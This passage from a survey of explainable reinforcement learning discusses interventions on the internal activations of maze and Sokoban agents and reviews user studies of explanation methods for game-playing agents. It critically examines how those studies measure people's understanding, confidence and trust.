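3. Change the signal while the screen stays the same. One way is to add a multiple of the probe's weights, $h' = h + \alpha w$. Another is to paste in activations recorded in a different state.
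4. Let the network finish its computation, and compare the action with the original one and with the result of a control edit.

A successful probe doesn't show that a signal caused the action, because a network can carry information it doesn't use. For example, a probe might detect the ghost perfectly even in the agent that always turns left. Only the third and fourth steps test whether the signal affects the action.

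### The maze-solving network

*Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (2023) applies this approach to a network that navigates mazes containing a piece of cheese. The network pursues more than one goal, depending on the context. The researchers identified 11 channels whose activity tracks the cheese's location. A channel is the grid of activations that a single filter produces as it passes over the image, so it can mark a place in the maze.

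To test these 11 channels, the researchers ran the network on one maze but replaced the channels' activity with activity recorded in a second maze. If the cheese was in a different place in the second maze, the network's behaviour changed.

That result alone would not prove much, since the second maze also had different walls, and any mismatch between the channels and the rest of the network might have disturbed its behaviour. As a control, the researchers replaced the channels' activity with activity from another maze that had the cheese in the same place as the original. This sometimes affected the behaviour too, but only weakly. They concluded that the channels influence the network's decision mostly through the location of the cheese, and slightly through other information.

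The control is good because it has almost the same side effects as the main experiment. In both cases, the pasted activity comes from an ordinary maze and doesn't match the walls on the screen. The main difference in side effects is that moving the cheese creates a conflict between the 11 channels and any other part of the network that still represents the cheese's original location.

If several channels encode the cheese's location, changing only one may have no effect, just as deleting one of the two ghosts has none. An experimenter who tested the channels one at a time could therefore wrongly conclude that the network ignores the cheese. Replacing all 11 together avoids this mistake but can't show how much each one contributes. To measure that, the experimenter could treat the channels as variables in the Halpern–Pearl definition and find the smallest group of other channels that must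 change before a given channel makes a difference.

### A plan inside a Sokoban agent

In the puzzle game Sokoban, a player pushes boxes onto marked squares. The player can't pull a box, so one careless push can make the puzzle unsolvable, which is why researchers often use the game to study planning. *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (2025) examines DRC, a model-free agent, meaning that its designers did not give it a model of the game to plan with. It is hard to tell from such an agent's moves whether it plans or just reacts to familiar positions, because both can lead to the same solution.

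The researchers first probed the agent's internal signals for concepts that a plan would need, such as the direction in which the agent will later push a box off a particular square. They then studied how these signals develop into a plan, and found that the plans predict the long-term effects of the agent's actions. Finally, they changed the signals and confirmed that this influenced which actions the agent chose. They describe the results as the first mechanistic evidence that model-free agents can learn to plan.

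The interventions are the most important part of this evidence because they show that changing the agent's internal prediction of its later actions changes what it does. In Madumal and colleagues' work, a separate network predicted the agent's later actions.

An edit that turns the agent left may not have changed a plan, because the edited activations might simply push the output towards "left". A more convincing test is to edit the planned route of a box on the far side of the board and check whether the agent's later moves fit the new route.

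Two further findings support the researchers' interpretation less directly. The plans appeared at the same stage of training when the agent began to play better with extra time to compute, as one would expect of a planner. This could be a coincidence, since agents acquire many abilities as they train. The researchers also found, through a qualitative analysis, that the agent's method strongly resembles a parallel search that works forwards from the start and backwards from the goal. This finding is more open to interpretation than the results of the interventions.

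### Editing the screen or editing the network

Tests on inputs work with almost any agent. MeanRESP needs only the agent's choices when it tests state features. VisionMask has to send training signals back through the agent's network, but once trained, it needs only the screen and the action. Tests on internal signals require access to the network's activations, and the experimenter has to guess which concepts to look for. A probe built for one agent may not work on another, because a second network trained on the same game can represent the ghost differently or not at all.

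Changing an agent's internal signals can settle questions that no change to the input can. Suppose someone claims that a Pac-Man agent turned left because it planned to reach a power pill in the far corner. Deleting the pill might make the agent turn right, but this would also happen if the agent had learned, without planning, to turn left whenever that corner contains a pill. If the experimenter finds a signal for the planned route, changes it while the pill stays on the screen, and the agent follows the new route, the claim has much better support. Surrogate graphs can't provide this evidence because they are fitted only to the agent's behaviour.

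The main weakness of an internal edit is that it may push the network into a state it never enters by itself. If the experimenter adds a large multiple of a probe's weights to the activations, the later layers receive values unlike any that occurred in training, and the agent may act strangely for that reason alone. Edited screens can cause the same problem, but a person can look at a screen and judge whether the game could have produced it, which nobody can do with a list of activations.

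As a precaution, the experimenter can use the smallest edit that changes the action and check that a random edit of the same size does not have the same effect. Comparing the edited activations with recorded ones shows how unusual they are. Pasting in recorded activity is safer than inventing new values, although its combination with the existing activity can still be new to the network. As with edits to the screen, it also helps to predict a specific result, such as the agent walking to the exact square where the edit has placed the cheese.

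At the junction, the experimenter could swap the ghost signal in both directions. In the first run, the screen shows the ghost, but the agent gets the signal recorded in an empty corridor. In the second, the corridor is empty, but the agent gets the signal recorded with the ghost there. If the agent turns right in the first run and left in the second, and swapping the signal between two screens with the same ghost doesn't change what the agent does, the signal very probably carries the ghost's influence on the turn.

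## Tests with people

A computer can check whether an agent changes its action in an altered state, but it takes a study with people to find out whether anyone learns something from looking at that state. Such studies are uncommon. *A Comparative User Evaluation of XRL Explanations using Goal Identification* (Towers, Du and colleagues, 2025) cites a survey of 74 papers on explainable reinforcement learning, only 16 of which included a study with people.

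### What the studies measure

Some tests measure what people can do after seeing an explanation. In task prediction, participants predict the agent's next action. According to Towers and colleagues, most earlier research on agents relied on this measure. It works less well for Atari games, where agents often succeed in ways that people find strange. Olson and colleagues avoided it because an earlier study had found that people who saw explanations sometimes predicted worse than random guessing.

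In flaw detection, participants compare two agents and say which one has a planted flaw. In goal identification, they say what an agent is trying to achieve, and the researchers know the intended answer because they chose the reward. In agent choice, participants pick the agent they would use for a given job. Researchers treat this as a measure of calibrated trust, which means relying on an agent for what it does well and not for what it does badly.

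Other measures record participants' opinions. Several studies use questionnaires developed by Robert Hoffman and colleagues, in which participants rate whether an explanation is satisfying, complete and detailed enough, or whether the agent seems predictable, reliable and safe. Researchers can also ask participants how sure they are of each answer and compare their confidence with how often they are right.

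People learn something about an agent just by watching it play, so a study needs a control group that watches the same play without the explanation to measure what the explanation adds, and not every study has one.

### Predicting the next action

Madumal and colleagues recruited 120 people through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay, and split them into four groups of 30. Everyone watched five 15-second clips of an agent playing StarCraft II. One group received no explanations, while the other three could ask "why?" or "why not?" about the agent's actions. Two of these three received answers from the action influence model, one with the ordinary causal graph and one with a more detailed graph. The third was told only which variables an action was likely to increase.

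Participants then watched eight new clips and predicted the agent's next action after each. They scored 2 points for a correct prediction, 1 for "I don't know" and 0 for a wrong one.

| Explanation | Average score out of 16 |
|---|---|
| Causal | 10.90 |
| Causal, with a more detailed graph | 10.20 |
| Relevant variables | 8.97 |
| None | 8.53 |

The causal group scored significantly higher than the group with no explanation (p = 0.006) and the group with relevant variables (p = 0.034). These p-values come from the paper's table because its text matches them to the wrong comparisons. A p-value is the probability of a difference at least this large if the explanations had no effect, and researchers usually call a result significant if its p-value is below 0.05. The more detailed graph did not significantly improve scores over no explanation (p = 0.097).

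Anyone who answered "I don't know" eight times would have scored 8, and people without an explanation did little better. When the researchers gave no points for "I don't know", the averages fell by at most 0.1, so hardly anyone had chosen it. The adjusted averages correspond to about 5.5 correct predictions out of eight with causal explanations and 4.2 without, a difference of a little more than one prediction.

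Participants did only slightly worse on the four clips that required them to combine causal chains from different examples, so they were probably not just recalling earlier answers. But they may have learned more about the game than about the agent. The graph shows how StarCraft II works, and participants rated their experience with it at only 2 out of 5 on average. A newcomer who learns that barracks produce marines can better predict what any sensible player will do. Experience did not correlate with scores, which is some evidence against this possibility, although the simplified game may have been unfamiliar even to regular players. A fifth group, given a short guide to the rules and no explanations of the agent, would have helped settle the question.

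Zhang and colleagues tested CausalXRL on eight experts, each with more than seven years' experience of strategy games. The experts predicted what would happen a few steps after a given state in MicroRTS. In one condition, they could inspect the local causal graph for that state. In the other, they could look back through earlier states and see how important each feature was, according to a method based on Shapley values. Each expert took part in both conditions, with different questions in each.

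The experts gave eight correct answers out of eight with the graph and four out of eight without it. If each expert answered once per condition, four did better with the graph and none did worse. If the graph had no effect, four changes would still all go in the same direction by chance one time in eight. Zhang and colleagues warn that they had too few participants for a statistical comparison and present the results as exploratory.

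The two conditions also differed in more than the graph. Experts with the graph could not look back through the game, which should have made their task harder, but the feature scores in the other condition may have distracted the experts who saw them. An experimenter was also present throughout on a video call. One expert could not make sense of the negative arrows running both ways between Heavies and Ranged units until the experimenter explained them. Someone using the graph without help might have given up or drawn the wrong conclusion.

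In the RACCER study, Gajcin tested how well people understood an agent in the gridworld with the dragon. Participants studied examples, such as an actual state and two altered states in which the agent would have chopped or shot instead, and then answered questions about the agent. Those who saw RACCER's states understood the agent better than those who saw states from GANterfactual-RL.

This comparison favours RACCER because the baseline is weak. In the computer tests on this gridworld, many of GANterfactual-RL's states failed to make the agent take the intended action, while all of RACCER's succeeded. If the examples in the study were similar, the people who saw RACCER's explanations received accurate ones, and those who saw GANterfactual-RL's received many false ones. A generator can win such a comparison even if its explanations help people no more than having no explanation would. In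 a separate study of semifactuals, Gajcin found no significant difference in understanding between people who saw explanations from the SGRL algorithms and people who saw S-GEN's.

Narayanan and colleagues found that complete descriptions of a policy generally worked better than contrastive ones. So although Miller found that people ask contrastive questions, contrastive answers may not be the best way to teach them about an agent.

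### Finding the agent that could not see its ship

Olson and colleagues tested whether 60 people could identify a Space Invaders agent that could not see its own ship. Participants played the game for five minutes and watched a video of each agent. The researchers then asked them which agent had a malfunctioning sensor, and whether it was blind to the aliens, the bullets, the ship or the barriers.

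Next, each person studied 20 screens, ten for each agent. Beside each was a second screen on which the agent would supposedly act differently, and a third picture that highlighted the differences. For half the participants, the second screen was an altered version from the generator. For the rest, it was the most similar real screen from recorded games. Participants ticked the objects that the agent seemed to pay attention to, and the software added up their ticks in a table and a chart. The researchers then asked the original two questions again.

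| Altered screens | Found the flawed agent, before | Found the flawed agent, after | Named the flaw, before | Named the flaw, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Generated | 57% | 90% | 0% | 60% |
| Retrieved from recorded games | 63% | 47% | 0% | 17% |

The generated screens clearly helped, with ten more people answering correctly at the end than at the start. The paper's statistical test mistakenly treats the answers before and after as if they came from different people, but correcting this would not change the conclusion. A test that compares each participant's answers before and after would give a p-value of about 0.02 at most, whichever participants had changed their answers.

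Results for the retrieved screens are less certain. The paper first reports that they significantly improved detection, but its table shows a decline. The decline was only five people and isn't significant, since even the pattern of changed answers most favourable to significance would give a p-value of 0.06. Olson and colleagues conclude that "No explanation is better than a bad explanation", which is plausible but goes further than these data support. The 17% who named the flaw are close to the 12.5% who would get both answers right by guessing.

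Participants often said the chart influenced their final answer. Both groups had the chart, so it cannot explain the difference between them, but the generated screens might be less useful to someone who doesn't keep a tally. The groups also saw different alternative actions. The researchers wanted to show each method at its best, so they chose the action that required the largest change inside the agent's network for the generated screens, and the action that required the smallest change for the retrieved screens.

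The retrieved screens were less helpful than the generated ones even though they were real, probably because they often changed many objects at once or moved the ship. In an earlier study by Olson and colleagues, people had rated the generated screens as less realistic than real ones.

The task suited these pictures unusually well because participants only had to notice that one object stayed in the same place. Unlike a developer testing a new agent, participants also knew that exactly one agent was faulty and had a list of four possible flaws.

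### Working out what an agent wants

In a harder task, Huber and colleagues showed people five typical moments from the play of each of three Pac-Man agents and asked which objects mattered most to each agent's strategy. Participants could choose up to two from a list of six: Pac-Man, normal pills, power pills, ghosts, blue ghosts and cherries. They earned a point for each agent if they chose the object its reward favoured and no other except Pac-Man, which did not affect the score. Someone who picked one object at random for each agent would average 0.5 points out of 3.

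The control group saw only the five moments and the agent's actions. The other two groups also had a slider under each picture that gradually turned it into an altered screen. GANterfactual-RL made the altered screens for one group, and the older generator from the Space Invaders study made them for the other.

| Explanation | People analysed | Average score out of 3 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 30 | 0.80 |
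| Older generator | 28 | 1.18 |
| GANterfactual-RL | 23 | 1.65 |

People who saw GANterfactual-RL's screens did significantly better than the control group (p = 0.001) and the group with the older generator (p = 0.038). They still earned only a little over half of the available points. Huber and colleagues compare their results with two similar studies, in which people earned 37% of the points with saliency maps and 60% with a breakdown of the agent's expected rewards. But to use the breakdown, researchers must design the agent for it from the start.

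The older generator's higher score is not an established result. Huber and colleagues expected its screens to mislead people, so they used a one-sided test that could only detect whether the control group did better. This gave p = 0.953. The opposite one-sided test would give about 0.05, but the direction of a test must be chosen before seeing the data. A two-sided test, which allows for a difference either way, would give about 0.09. Huber and colleagues nevertheless present the improvement as a finding in their discussion.

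The groups also shrank unevenly. Each began with 30 people, and the researchers excluded those who gave nonsensical answers, finished much faster than average or never looked at an altered screen. The last rule could not apply to the control group, which had no altered screens, so the researchers may have left careless people in that group while removing them from the others.

If everyone excluded had scored zero, the GANterfactual-RL average would fall to about 1.27, still well above the control group's 0.80, but its lead over the older generator would shrink from 0.47 to 0.17. The benefit over no explanation therefore looks fairly secure, unlike the difference between the generators. By chance, the group that saw GANterfactual-RL's screens also had the most positive attitudes to AI.

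People learned something true about the agents from GANterfactual-RL's Pac-Man screens, even though about half of the screens do not make the agent take the intended action. They may have ignored the stated action and noted which objects kept changing, as participants could in the Space Invaders study. If so, a good score shows that the pictures contained useful clues, but not that each picture correctly explained a decision.

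Huber and colleagues also asked participants which of two agents they would choose to score more points, and which to survive longer. Neither type of altered screen improved these choices. The researchers suggest that people need to understand both the game and the agent's strategy. Many assume that surviving longer leads to a higher score, but the agent that avoided ghosts survived the longest and scored the least. Someone could understand this agent's strategy and still wrongly choose it to score points.

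People in the COViz study did best when they had both the videos and a breakdown of expected rewards, probably because the breakdown shows what the agent values and the videos show what happens after its choices.

### Four explanations that were not counterfactual

Towers and colleagues compared four explanation methods in a study with 100 people. They trained four Ms. Pac-Man agents, rewarding one for eating dots, one for eating energy pills and ghosts, one for surviving and one for losing a life as quickly as possible. Participants saw a moment from the game with an explanation of an agent's decision, and chose which of the four goals the agent was pursuing. Each person answered four questions per method, which gave 400 answers for each method. Guessing would be right 25% of the time.

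The four methods were a video of the agent in a similar situation during training, a description of the rewards the agent expected over the next 40 steps, a saliency map, and a sentence stating the agent's next action. None of them was counterfactual. The last two columns give participants' average ratings on a scale from 1 to 5.

| Explanation | Correct answers | Confidence | Self-rated understanding |
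|---|---|---|---|
| Video of a similar situation | 53.0% | 3.48 | 3.56 |
| Expected rewards | 34.9% | 2.94 | 3.01 |
| Next action in words | 28.7% | 3.25 | 3.50 |
| Saliency map | 22.5% | 2.98 | 3.23 |

Participants did better than chance on every goal only when they saw the video. With the expected rewards, they did better than chance overall, but mainly because of the agent that tried to lose a life. It was the only one with negative rewards, so participants could recognise it from a minus sign, and 50.5% did. On the other three goals, they did little better than chance. With the sentence about the next action, participants did well only on the surviving agent, probably because they favoured "survive" whatever they saw.

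With saliency maps, the most common answer was wrong for all four goals. For example, people mistook the agent that was trying to lose a life for one that was eating dots. Atrey and colleagues had warned against reading explanations into the maps this way.

The comparison has several weaknesses. A saliency map and a description of the next action both concern a single decision, so they were unlikely to reveal a long-term goal. The video mostly shows the agent playing, and no control group watched ordinary play, so we can't tell whether choosing a similar situation from training added anything. Towers also helped develop the two methods that came first and second. Towers and colleagues report that some participants found the instructions confusing, and say they would add attention checks and more questions per method if they repeated the study.

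Adding counterfactual states to this comparison would be useful. The scores from Huber and colleagues can't be used for this, because their participants chose from a different list and could select two objects.

### Confidence without accuracy

Participants in the four-method study were often sure of wrong answers. They said they were confident or very confident in 859 of the 1,600 answers, and about 38% of those were correct, compared with 35% of all answers. Confidence predicted accuracy only for the video, where people were right 60% of the time when very confident and 31% when unconfident. With the sentence about the next action, very confident answers were right 21% of the time, slightly worse than guessing.

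Self-rated understanding was no better a guide to accuracy. People felt that they understood the sentence almost as well as the video (3.50 against 3.56), although the video led to nearly twice as many correct answers. The rating may be explained by how easy a sentence such as "the agent will move left" is to understand, but such a sentence gives very little information about what the agent is trying to achieve. The expected rewards received the lowest ratings but led to the second-highest accuracy.

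People in the StarCraft II study may have shown the same overconfidence. Those given no explanation got almost half of their predictions wrong, but hardly any of them answered "I don't know", although that answer earned a point.

### Satisfaction and trust

In Olson and colleagues' Space Invaders study, all 60 participants called the explanations useful, but the half who saw the retrieved screens became slightly worse, as a group, at finding the flawed agent. Both methods would have appeared to succeed if the researchers had collected only opinions.

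In an earlier study, Olson and colleagues asked 30 people to rate their own understanding of an agent before and after seeing ten generated screens. The rating rose for 15 people, fell for 8 and stayed the same for 7, which was not a significant improvement (p = 0.098). Because people rated themselves, even a significant improvement would have shown only that they felt better informed.

The Pac-Man study found the opposite mismatch. People who saw altered screens identified the agents' goals at least as well as the control group, which received no explanations, but were less satisfied. After the goal task, the control group gave an average satisfaction rating of 3.77 out of 5, compared with 3.20 for people who saw the older generator's screens (p = 0.004). The group that saw GANterfactual-RL's screens learned the most but was also clearly less satisfied than the control group. The paper says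 only that these screens did not increase satisfaction, but its one-sided test for an increase gave p = 0.996, and a value so close to 1 indicates a decrease. A two-sided test would give about 0.008.

Huber and colleagues suggest that the altered screens took more effort to interpret, and participants complained about visual flaws in them. The control group had only the five moments of play to judge, and may have found them satisfying because nothing in them was confusing.

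In the StarCraft II study, people given causal explanations predicted the agent better than people given a list of relevant variables or no explanation, but they did not feel that they understood it significantly better. People rated the causal explanations as more complete, detailed and satisfying than the list, but only the rating for detail was significantly higher than with no explanation.

Their trust in the agent also didn't increase significantly. Madumal and colleagues suggest that people may need more interaction with the agent, or that it was "simply not a trustworthy Starcraft II player". The second possibility shows a problem with using trust to measure success, because a good explanation of a flawed agent should make people trust it less. An increase in trust is good only if the agent deserves it, and a questionnaire can't determine that. Agent choice is a better measure because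 it has right and wrong answers.

Two other studies add to the evidence that people can like an explanation without benefiting from it. Participants rated the semifactuals from SGRL highly, but Gajcin found no significant effect on their understanding. ACTER's explanations raised people's confidence but not their performance. The eight experts who tested CausalXRL predicted well and gave mostly high ratings, averaging above 4 out of 5, but eight people are too few to establish that good predictions and high ratings usually go together.

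Higher ratings accompanied better performance in some comparisons but not in others, so ratings cannot replace a test of performance. The results also don't show that people simply prefer bad explanations. Towers and colleagues describe the Pac-Man study by Huber and colleagues as another example of poor performance despite high confidence, but that study measured satisfaction rather than confidence, and the participants who performed best were among the less satisfied.

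Ratings are still worth collecting because people are unlikely to keep using a tool that annoys them, and their comments can identify specific faults, such as the visual flaws in the generated screens. But preferences alone can mislead. The pilot survey by van der Waa and colleagues, for example, recorded which explanations people preferred but not which taught them more.

### Better tests of understanding

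In 2025, Gyevnar and Towers proposed measuring explanations by objective tests of what people can do with them, such as identifying an agent's goal. These tests have right answers, so researchers can compare methods without relying on how the explanations make people feel. They also match a developer's need to find out why an agent misbehaves and what to change.

Even on an objective test, participants can find the right answer without understanding the agent. Participants recognised the life-losing agent from a minus sign, and people in the StarCraft II study may have improved because they learned the rules.

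Researchers can avoid this by choosing questions on which knowledge of the game and knowledge of the agent lead to different answers. With the Pac-Man agent that always turns left at the junction, they could show people several decisions with explanations, then ask what the agent will do when the corridor on the right is empty and leads to a pill. People who know the game but not the agent will answer "right", and only those who have noticed that the ghost makes no difference will answer "left". A second group could answer the same question about the ghost-avoiding agent, to check that the explanations don't lead people to say "left" whichever agent they see.

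Researchers could use the same design to test whether people notice a false explanation. They would first run the agent on every altered screen, then show one group only the screens on which it takes the stated action and another group only those on which it doesn't. If both groups predicted the agent equally well, the stated actions could not be helping them.
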